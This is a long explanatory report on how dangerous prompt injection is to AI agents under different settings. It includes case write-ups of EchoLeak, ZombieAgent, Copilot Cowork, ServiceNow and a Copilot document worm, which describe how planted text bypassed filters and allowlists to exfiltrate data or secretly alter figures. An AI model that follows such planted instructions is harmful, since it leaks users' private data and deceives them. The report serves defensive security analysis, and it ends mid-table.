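# How Dangerous Prompt Injection Is Under Default and Unusual Settings

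## What prompt injection is and what counts as a default setting

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI model that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The attacker supplies text, and the model treats it as an instruction that its user or operator did not intend. The name dates from 2022. Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he modelled it on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

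How much an attacker gains depends on what the model can do besides generate text. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to it, such as opening a web page, reading a file, sending a message, or running a command.

Suppose a developer has a coding agent open in a project folder and asks it to summarise a web page that an attacker controls. The software passes the request to the model along with its standing rules, and the model responds with a call to the tool that fetches pages. The software fetches the page and appends its text to everything the model has seen so far. The model then produces its next output from all of this text. Normally that output is a summary. If the page contains a planted instruction and the model follows it, the output may instead be another tool call,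 perhaps one that opens a file of passwords in the project folder, and the next call may send the contents to the attacker. Sending private data to an attacker is called exfiltration. The developer was not careless and may not notice anything unusual.

Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through content it reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions. Willison uses "jailbreaking" for tricks that get a chatbot to say something forbidden, which many people also call prompt injection. He separates the two because developers who confuse them tend to dismiss both as an embarrassment for the model vendor.

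The definition also excludes some attacks that look similar. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run malicious code hidden in an archive it had downloaded. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison first classified this as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker's site. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in isolation with restricted network access, which would help against both kinds of attack.

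*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. Until then, they observed, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. The team built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, email and memory that returned prepared content. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, in the sidebar of the Edge browser, where it could read the open page only if the user had enabled that feature. They put instructions in a part of the page's code that visitors never see, and the chatbot followed them. In one session it got the user, played by a researcher, to reveal his name, then pressed him to open a link designed to send the name to the attacker. Requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them were not blocked when they were placed in a page. The team knew of no effective fix at the time.

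### Why models confuse data with instructions

Programmers ended most SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database engine separately, which lets the engine keep them apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its privileges. He thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be fully fixed, and he advises designers to limit what a tricked model can do.

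A little notation shows where the distinction gets lost. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a test of agents against indirect prompt injection, write an agent's context at step *t* as

C_t = (C_sys-dev, C_user, C_agent,t, C_env,t).

The four parts of the context are the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and anything that has come in from outside. Only the rules and the request carry authority. The software then turns the context into a single sequence of tokens, x_t = Γ(C_t), and the model chooses its next action based on that sequence, u_t = Π(x_t). In the developer's case, the attacker's page is in C_env and the request for a summary is in C_user, but the model receives both in the same sequence.

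Developers label the text a model reads with role tags, which show where the user's words begin, where a tool's output begins and, in models that reason before answering, where the model's own reasoning begins. Training is supposed to teach the model to obey text under the user's tag and to treat text under the tool's tag only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags work this way and found that models judge who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

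The main experiment added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. Each forgery imitated the style of the target model's private reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Without the forgeries, six OpenAI models complied with 0 to 4% of the requests. With them, the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, was 17 to 52% on the three GPT-5 models and above 80% on the other three. The style of the forgery mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, but average success fell from 61% to 10% when a second model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose and kept its argument.

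Those figures come from harmful requests typed into a chat, so they measure a direct attack. Ye and colleagues also ran a test very close to the developer's case. They planted text in a Wikipedia page and asked an agent to summarise it. The agent had a command line and a file of secrets in its workspace. When the planted text was only a fake user command, the attack succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, except on the smallest open model, where it reached 26%. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the success rate to 56 to 70%. The team counted any attempt to send the file as a success, even if the upload failed.

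Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal state which role it assigns to a piece of text. The classifiers still rated user-style text placed under a tool's tag as 76 to 88% user. Across 1,000 planted commands, the success rate rose from 2% for those that registered least as user text to 70% for those that registered most. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in the four modest-sized open models they examined. The success rates are a poorer guide to current products, because the attacked models date from 2025 and Ye and colleagues expected later models to learn to spot this forgery through training. They doubt that learning to recognise known attacks one by one will fix the underlying confusion.

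### The lethal trifecta

A model that follows a planted instruction can do harm only through what it can access and do. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft by anyone who can add text to what it reads. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, though a planted instruction might still make the agent delete files or corrupt the summary.

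The developer's agent has access to the project folder and the attacker's page. It is harder to tell whether it can also send data out, because opening a web page can itself send data. The server receives the address the agent requests, including anything the agent wrote into it, as Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023. A single tool can therefore supply two parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is the ordinary Claude chat application, which holds memories of past conversations and has a tool for opening web pages that can both bring in hostile text and send data out.

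Vendors promptly fixed the flaws of this kind that Willison had collected, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. They cannot do this when users combine tools themselves. Willison singles out the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools from different suppliers into one agent. Each tool may look harmless alone, but together they can complete the trifecta.

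### The parts of a configuration

Two results from 2026 show how much the set-up can matter. Both involve Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, an agent program that people run themselves and connect to their own accounts. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it leak a secret. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. Zhao and colleagues ran 169 attacks against OpenClaw with each of five models, including Opus 4.6, and the overall success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% across the models.

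The attackers differed in skill and goals, but part of the gap probably comes from the channels. Irarrázaval's challenge took place by email, and he had given the assistant written rules against acting on instructions in emails. Zhao and colleagues also connected WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups, where a stranger could address the agent. The group-chat attacks made up 15 of the 169 cases and worked on every model. Even the most resistant model failed in 18 cases (10.7%), so most of its failures came from group chat.

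A useful description of an agent therefore has to cover at least seven things.

| Part | In the developer's case | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the coding agent | How often planted text succeeds as an instruction |
| Tools | Page fetcher, file reader, command line | What a followed instruction can do |
| Connected accounts | None, or a mailbox and a code-hosting account | Which further data and identities are in reach |
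| Approval rule | Which actions wait for the developer's consent | Whether anyone checks an action beforehand |
| Sandbox | Perhaps the project folder only | Which files and programs the agent can touch |
| Network access | Off, limited to listed sites, or open | Where data can go |
| Who can put content before the agent | The owner of the web page | Who can attempt an attack at all |

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. A standing permission is a saved rule that lets the agent take a class of actions without asking again. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach, and it holds regardless of what the model outputs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for its coding agent Codex, describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate layers, and a user can change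 either one alone.

Security testers set out these choices in a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and controls, what the target looks like and what counts as success. TechInformed reports that joint guidance on AI agents from six national cyber agencies lists design and configuration among five areas of risk.

### Default, opt-in, discouraged and self-built

A default setting is the state a product is in when the user or administrator has changed nothing. In a typical project folder on a developer's own machine, Codex can by default edit files in that folder and run commands that have no network access, and it asks before going further. By default, its web search gives the agent stored copies of pages from an index that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but still tells users to distrust the results.

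An opt-in setting is a documented option that someone must switch on. Internet access for the cloud version of Codex is a clear example. It was off by default at launch, as Willison noted at the time in *Codex agent internet access*. OpenAI's instructions listed prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets among the risks of enabling it.

A discouraged setting is one the maker warns against. The usual example is bypass mode, in which the agent acts without approval prompts or automatic checks. Anthropic tells Claude Code users to reserve it for isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines, and states that it gives no protection against prompt injection. OpenAI marks the Codex version as not recommended. That version turns off approval prompts, removes the sandbox, and switches web search from stored copies to live pages, so a developer who only wanted fewer interruptions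 changes all three. Yet OpenAI suggests the same setting for people who run Codex inside a container that is itself the security boundary, so whether the setting is reckless depends on where the agent runs.

Some set-ups have no default chosen by a maker. For example, Zhao and colleagues put OpenClaw on a rented server and gave it a browser, a Gmail account, three chat services and a cryptocurrency wallet. Every piece was a normal product, but the operator chose the combination.

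These categories are harder to apply in practice, partly because two people who say they tested Claude Code "on default" may have tested different modes. In Claude Code's settings files, the value `default` selects Manual mode, in which the agent asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Since version 2.1.283, however, interactive terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions. Non-interactive runs start in Manual mode.

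Defaults also change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers at first had to enable auto mode before they could select it. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the starting mode on most plans. A test report that gives neither a version nor a date may describe a default that no longer exists.

The hardest products to classify are those that do nothing until someone connects them to something. A newly installed mail assistant has no mailbox, so it has no private data and no stranger can reach it. Connecting a mailbox is a deliberate step, and on a strict reading an opt-in. It also supplies most of the trifecta, because a mailbox is full of private data and anyone who knows the address can put text in it. On the strict reading, a flaw in the assistant does not affect the default product, which is accurate but does not help a person who installed it to read mail. It makes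 more sense to count the connection a product exists to make as ordinary use, and to keep "opt-in" for choices that many users never face. Scoring a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, requires a similar judgement about what a reasonable configuration is.

That rule clearly classifies the mail assistant, but other cases remain unclear. For example, Microsoft left the decision to the user in the 2023 Edge sidebar, though reading the open page was a large part of the sidebar's purpose.

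## The conditions an attack needs before it does harm

Six conditions must be met before the developer loses the passwords in the project folder. The attacker must place content, the agent must read it, and the model must act on it. The settings must then permit the action, the agent must have access to something valuable, and the result must either get back to the attacker or do damage immediately. The attack fails if any one of these conditions isn't met. Different settings affect each condition.

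### From the planted page to the stolen file

The attacker in the running example meets the first condition by owning the page. Other attackers need somewhere else to write, such as the emails, group-chat messages, local files, code repositories and responses of other programs that Zhao and colleagues list. No setting stops a stranger from publishing text, so users can only choose which of these places the agent reads. Developers who build on Claude's page-fetching tool can limit it to listed domains, cap the number of fetches or turn it off, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* suggests all three where data theft is a concern. A listed site can still contain hostile text if visitors can post there.

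The developer meets the second condition by naming the page. An attack is harder when the agent has to find the text itself, a step most tests skip. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search a collection and pass the model the few documents most similar to the user's question. Across 11 standard collections, the search never returned ordinary planted text for natural questions. When the team added a short string of words tuned to a particular question, the search returned the text nearly every time. In one test, a single email led GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to send out the user's login keys in over 80% of trials. To tune the string, a real attacker would have to guess what the user will ask.

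An agent may also finish its work before it reaches the planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios with the text at five depths. Each step deeper added three or four scenarios in which the agent never reached the text.

Product design also affects whether a planted instruction reaches the agent. With Codex's default web search, the agent sees the attacker's page only if OpenAI's index contains a copy. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a separate model call reads the page for most fetches, and the main agent receives only that call's answer. A planted instruction then reaches the main agent, which has the tools, only if the answer includes it.

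Whether the model acts on injected text depends on which model the user picked and what the text asks for. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* covers 20 scenarios. The attack failed at every depth in the five that called for destructive or high-privilege actions, such as deleting files or secretly copying someone into emails. Requests to send an email or change permissions worked more often. The sample is small, but the difference matters because the attacker chooses what to ask for.

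The fourth condition concerns permission. In both Manual mode and auto mode, Claude Code can read a file in the project folder without asking, so the controls mostly apply to the second step of the theft, sending the contents out. If the agent tries to send them with a network command, Claude Code asks the developer in Manual mode, passes the command to the checking model in auto mode, and runs it in bypass mode. Anthropic removes tool results from the checking model's input, so text on the attacker's page cannot reach that model directly. By default, the checking model blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses and allows read-only web requests. A read-only request can carry sensitive data in its address, so both rules apply and the outcome depends on the checking model's judgement.

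The agent's access depends on both settings and the developer's habits. The password file is in the project folder because the developer left it there. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Anthropic's cloud sessions never hold the user's GitHub credential, only a short-lived one for that session. On the developer's own machine, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for permission before its file tools read anything outside the project folder. In Auto mode, it asks the first time and stops asking if the user agrees to keep allowing such reads.

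An attack can still do harm inside a container. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a container with full access, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including the user's Codex credentials. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker can still steal these credentials but can do less harm with them.

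To complete the theft, the attacker needs a way to get the data out. If a user enables network access for the commands Codex runs, those commands have unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a separate filter. Data can also leak through allowed sites. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose desktop agent, limited outbound traffic to certain domains, but Willison reports that the security firm PromptArmor got files out through one of them, Anthropic's own. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an opt-in setting for ChatGPT that limits outbound requests. It addresses only this last condition, so planted text can still reach the model and distort its answer.

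Some attacks do harm without sending anything back to the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which one scenario involved an assistant sorting a user's email. The planted text told the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, and limiting the assistant's network access would not have prevented this.

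### Multiplying the chances

If E1 to E6 stand for the six conditions, the probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(E1) × P(E2 | E1) × P(E3 | E1, E2) × … × P(E6 | E1, …, E5),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the developer has already opened the attacker's page, so the first two factors are 1. The model follows the instruction 2% of the time, the settings permit the action in 50% of those cases, a valuable file is within reach in 50% of what remains, and the data gets out 80% of the time. The product is 0.4%. With every route out closed, it is zero for data theft, however gullible the model is.

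The formula is exact only if each factor comes from cases that met all the earlier conditions. Measuring the factors separately and multiplying them gives wrong answers when they are correlated. Suppose half of all users turn on a full-access setting that permits every action and opens the network, while the other half have neither. Each condition then holds for 50% of users, and both hold for the same 50%, but multiplying the two rates gives 25%.

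The full-access setting in Codex changes at least three of the six conditions at once: what the agent reads, what it may do and where data can go. Claude Code's auto mode does not support older models such as Opus 4.5, so a developer who selects one of them also gets a different approval rule.

Attackers can also meet several conditions at once by looking for an action that the model tends to carry out, that the settings permit, and that does damage without needing a way to send data out. A success rate averaged over many kinds of action will understate what such an attacker can do.

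Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give a compact version of the calculation. Let *q* be the probability that a defence leaves the forbidden content visible to the model. The risk that the model outputs something forbidden is then

R = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed,

where p_open is the chance of a violation when the content is visible and p_closed is the chance when it is not. If a separate check misses at most a share *r* of the forbidden actions the model proposes, the risk that one goes ahead is at most r × R. For example, if q is 10%, p_open 20%, p_closed 0.1% and r 11%, R is about 2.1% and the final risk is at most about 0.23%.

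The formula separates two kinds of defence. A filter that removes the planted text lowers *q*, while a warning in the prompt may lower p_open but leaves *q* at 1, because the model still sees the text. The value of *r* has to be the miss rate for actions that a hijacked model proposes, because a check that catches most of a model's ordinary mistakes may miss more of the actions that an attacker designed to look routine.

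### Risk across all users

To find the total risk from a product, one has to add up its configurations:

R_total = Σ_c (s_c × m_c × p_c × h_c).

For each configuration *c*, s_c is its share of use, m_c is the chance that a session meets an attack, p_c is the chance that the attack then succeeds, and h_c is the average harm of a success. The first two conditions determine m_c and the other four determine p_c. Published attack success rates usually estimate only p_c. *PIPETTE* (2026), for instance, defines the rate over tasks that already contain an attack, so the rate does not include m_c.

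The numbers in this table are illustrative. They assume that every configuration meets attacks equally often and that every success does the same harm.

| Case | Configuration | Share of sessions | Success rate | Successes per million attacked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common loose setting | Default | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
| | Looser setting | 25% | 5% | 12,500 |
| Rare, very weak set-up | Default | 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 |
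| | Rare set-up | 0.1% | 80% | 800 |

The quarter of sessions that use the common loose setting produce about 94% of the successful attacks. A perfect default would prevent 750 successful attacks, while moving half of the looser sessions to the existing default would prevent 6,125. The one session in a thousand that uses the rare set-up adds about as much to the total as all the others combined.

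A 25% share for a loose setting is realistic, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The assumption that each successful attack does equal harm is weaker. If the people on the looser setting mostly work in disposable containers, where a success does a twentieth of the harm, their share of the total harm falls from 94% to about 45%. It rises again if they also let their agents read more of the open web. Estimating the harm from a setting therefore requires knowing how much damage a success can do and how much untrusted content the agents read, as well as how many people use the setting and how often attacks succeed against it.

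### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and reaches 63% after 1,000. This is why Willison calls stopping 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security, where a persistent attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

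The assumption that tries are independent often fails, most simply when the tries are nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, describes a test that sent a model the same text 100 times, with the model set to choose its most likely output each time. Almost nothing varied between the tries, so they were closer to one attempt than to 100. The study recommends counting the distinct responses.

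The formula is also wrong for repeated tries against one target when *p* is an average over targets that differ. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on one target in ten and never on the rest. The average is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds against a randomly chosen target is only about 10%, because nine targets in ten are immune. *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives each target its own hidden success rate and treats tries as independent only once that rate is fixed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models those rates with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. With an average of 1% and most targets near zero (α = 0.1, β = 9.9), the chance of at least one success in 100 tries against one target is about 22%. If every try goes to a new random target, the formula is correct with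 the average rate, and the chance of at least one success is 63%.

Earlier attempts sometimes change the odds of later ones. A developer may notice a failed attack and block it, or the attacker may learn from it. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row. In Anthropic's own study, human reviewers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the checking model, and fewer still as sessions went on. Repeated attempts might therefore leave the decision to the user, the weaker reviewer.

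A successful attack can also give the attacker further opportunities. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks into stages, as analysts do for malware, and finds that incidents have grown from two stages to as many as five. In some, a single injection persists across sessions, so the attacker does not have to repeat it.

A long run of failed attacks offers only limited reassurance. Even if the 6,000 failed attempts on Irarrázaval's email assistant had been independent and equally good, they would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.05% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level.

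### Risk to one known target

Total risk matters to a company deciding which flaw to fix first. A person whom an attacker has singled out faces a different calculation. Their configuration is whatever it is, so its share of use drops out, and if the attacker can email them, the chance of meeting an attack is close to 1. The remaining risk is

R_target = [1 − (1 − p_c)^k] × h_c,

provided that the tries are independent.

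An attack on someone with the rare set-up from the table succeeds 80% of the time, so an attacker who tries twice has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If the set-up were 100 times rarer, its share of the total risk would fall from 44% to under 1%, but this person would be just as exposed. Rarity protects them only if it keeps attackers from learning about the set-up or preparing for it.

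A targeted attacker may also know the user's exact task. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compare such attackers with those who have to write one attack for many unseen tasks. In their tests, the general attacks worked at least as well as the task-specific ones, so keeping a task secret may not help much. The target model mattered more, since attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

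In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, competitors saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. The team treats its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. The results are therefore more informative about a well-prepared attack on a known person than about an average session.

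OpenAI appears to have designed Lockdown Mode for such people. Willison quotes its security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the setting "is not meant for everyone". Stuckey recommended it to people whose identity, work or data puts them at elevated risk, and for whom the protection is worth losing the features it removes.

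## Flaws that worked against products as shipped

Researchers have successfully used prompt injection against mainstream products whose users had not changed any security settings. In some cases, the user had only asked the assistant a question. In others, the user had first connected a mailbox or added a file, both intended uses of those products.

### An email and an image

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. The security firm Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the attacker only had to send an employee one email, from any address, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a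 question, Copilot searched their mail and files for relevant text and could pick up the email along with internal documents. Aim wrote the email to match questions on many workplace topics, to overcome the retrieval barrier that Chang and colleagues measured. Ravia gives no figure for how often Copilot retrieved it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past several Microsoft safeguards. A classifier that screens for planted instructions missed the email because its text read like a request to a human colleague. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed one way of writing them, so an answer could include an image whose address contained private data, and the user's browser would request that image automatically. Microsoft had also limited which sites the page could load images from, but one permitted site, a Teams service, would fetch an outside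 address for the browser. The user saw at most what looked like a broken image.

Ravia calls the attack zero-click because the employee didn't have to click anything the attacker sent. The employee did have to use Copilot, and only material that Copilot had loaded into the conversation could leak. This included the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved, so it could still be a lot.

Ravia, of Aim, writes that Aim knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports a milder statement from Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, that the default configuration left most organisations at risk, which suggests that some were safe. On either account, organisations that kept the default settings were exposed.

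Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. In its advisory that June, it reported no exploitation and told customers they didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

According to Ravia, EchoLeak lacked two restrictions found in earlier attacks. In those attacks, the user had to point the chatbot at a hostile page or file, or the attacker could get out only certain data. This narrower claim is more defensible than Reddy and Gujral's, which is that EchoLeak was the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a production system. Their claim is too broad, since Willison described EchoLeak at the time as an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products.

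Superhuman, an email service with a built-in assistant, could leak data the same way. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the user asks for a summary of the past hour's mail, which includes an unopened email with a planted instruction. The assistant's answer then includes an image whose address contains the contents of other emails. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Superhuman also restricted where images could load from, but it allowed Google's document site. Willison identifies this as the root cause, because Google hosts forms on the same site and a form stores the data sent in a request.

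Even with the Google route closed, an attacker could have had Superhuman's mail assistant send the data directly, because it could open any web address while searching the web. PromptArmor also found the image weakness in two sister products, but the risk differed greatly. Superhuman Go reads web pages and connects to outside services. When a user asked it about a page of customer reviews, text planted there made it leak financial figures from the user's Gmail. Grammarly's document assistant appeared to have access only to the open document and the user's questions, so it would rarely handle private data and hostile text together.

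PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. The company patched more flaws on 11 January 2026, the day before PromptArmor published.

### Connected apps and memory

ChatGPT can read a user's mailbox only after the user connects it, which takes a few clicks. In September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, an attack on users who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A planted email made the agent collect private data from the inbox and open a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so a company monitoring its own computers might see no trace of the theft.

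OpenAI responded to attacks of this kind by letting ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as given, so that it could not add data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker supplies many complete addresses in advance, and ChatGPT conveys the data through the order in which it opens them. To trigger the attack, the user only had to ask for something involving Gmail. Radware reports a 100% success rate for an improved version but does not give the number of attempts.

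A second version relied on ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default. The user shared a file containing planted text, and ChatGPT saved the attacker's rules as memories. From then on, even in new chats, ChatGPT read an email from the attacker and followed its instructions before answering each message. OpenAI had partly guarded against this by preventing a chat from using memory after a connected app, but a chat could still use a connected app after memory. Radware also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that doesn't require a way to send data out.

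Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that connected apps left beta only in December, so for most of that time the attack depended on a feature still in testing. Connecting a mailbox to an AI agent is no longer unusual. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 survey by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email. The figure covers agents in general, so it does not show how many ChatGPT users were exposed.

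The same article describes a flaw in Manus, another agent that people connect to Gmail. Manus normally detected planted instructions and warned the owner. When researchers at Salt Labs disguised their instructions as unusual code, Manus ran the code on its server to decode it and warned the owner only afterwards. Manus has since been patched.

### Messages that need no approval

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works across a user's email, files and Teams chats with the user's own permissions. Microsoft offers it in early access under the label "Frontier". According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for approval before it sends an email or posts in Teams. However, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, reports that Cowork sends messages to the user's own account without asking, and that users have no setting to change this.

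The attack began with a skill, a file of instructions that teaches the agent a task, which the user had found online and uploaded. Five of its 81 lines were malicious. Microsoft 365 can create links that let anyone who has them download a file without logging in. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork obtained such links to the user's files and put them in a Teams message to the user, hidden in the addresses of outside images. Opening the message loaded the images and gave the attacker the links.

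The attack succeeded in all five trials, including when the model was set to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The stronger model leaked more than the automatic setting because it searched more thoroughly for recent documents. Five trials with one skill file show that the attack is practical but do not give a dependable success rate. PromptArmor states that the planted text could also come from web pages or connected tools, but the trials it reports used a skill, which the user had chosen to install and which an agent is meant to follow.

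PromptArmor considered the problem a design flaw and published it to inform users, but reported a separate sandbox vulnerability to Microsoft privately. PromptArmor describes no fix for the message route. Administrators can make the stolen links useless by blocking file downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but users then cannot print or sync those files or open them in desktop Word or Excel. Scheduled tasks make the exposure worse, because a weekly recap is an obvious task to automate and nobody is watching when it runs.

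### Agents that recruit other agents

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist platform adds AI agents to that software. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that three defaults together let one agent enlist another. The default language model supported agent discovery. ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team if a customer deployed them to the same channel, and it marked each published agent as discoverable.

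Costello tested this with two ready-made ServiceNow agents, deployed where only an administrator could use them. One sorts help-desk tickets, and the other reads, creates and updates records. From a low-privileged account that could file tickets but not read other people's, he filed a ticket containing a planted instruction. When the administrator asked the sorting agent to handle the ticket, it called the second agent, which copied text from a restricted ticket into Costello's own. Agents on the platform normally act with the privileges of whoever starts the conversation, so they followed the planted instruction with the administrator's privileges. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and, on a system that could send email, to mail records out.

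ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello accepted that description, but in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), he calls the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from default options. He and ServiceNow disagree on whether a vendor should ship software that behaves this way and leave customers to make it safe.

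Costello's own findings partly support ServiceNow's position. He writes that these attacks succeed only when an agent's tools run without supervision. Administrators can require a person to review each action by a powerful tool, and they can put agents in separate teams. A system-wide option that overrides such reviews is off by default. The discovery feature is also meant to let agents share work, and customers who did not want it could turn it off.

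The case against the defaults is that an administrator may not know there is anything to turn off. Costello found that agents are often grouped into teams without users realising it. Someone who checks only the ticket-sorting agent will see that it reads and summarises tickets, but not that it can call on an agent able to change records. Only people who look for a note in the documentation will see it, and the note does not change existing teams.

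The discovery settings were insecure defaults. It is less certain that the whole attack worked by default, because Costello does not state whether the two ready-made agents run unsupervised when a customer first deploys them. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But a feature can work as designed and still be unsafe to leave on for everyone, so ServiceNow's reply that the behaviour was intended does not answer the criticism.

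### Damage without theft

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found an attack that doesn't need a way to send data out. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes a user who drafts a report with Copilot and includes a Word document containing hidden instructions as source material. Copilot changes the new report and copies the instructions into it. If a colleague later uses that report as a source, the same thing happens again, even if the original document is gone.

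In the demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure and did not disclose the change or the copied text. The instructions were in small white type, which a reader would miss. Word removes colour and size before passing text to the model, so the model received them as ordinary text. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) adds that the user need not attach the malicious file. In one test, Copilot searched the user's OneDrive, found the file outside the folder that held the other sources, and used it. The attack still required the file to be in OneDrive and Copilot to select it as relevant.

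Måløy calls this a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, but it spreads far more slowly than most worms because each copy requires someone to start another drafting or editing session with an infected file. The danger is greatest in companies that build each quarter's report from the last one. The second infected file is a colleague's document, so the usual advice to distrust outside files no longer helps.

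Måløy reported the attack on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In early April, Microsoft released a new editing feature that stopped his original wording, but a reworded version worked the day he verified the fix. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, and the next day the full attack worked on the newer GPT-5.6. It still worked when Måløy published his findings on 28 July, after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. He withheld the working text. The Hacker News found no CVE number or separate Microsoft advisory for the flaw, and no reports of attackers using it.

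### How harmless defaults combine

The six main cases differ in how much the user had to do and in whether the vendor found a repair.

| Case | Default or ordinary opt-in | What the user did | Outlet | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
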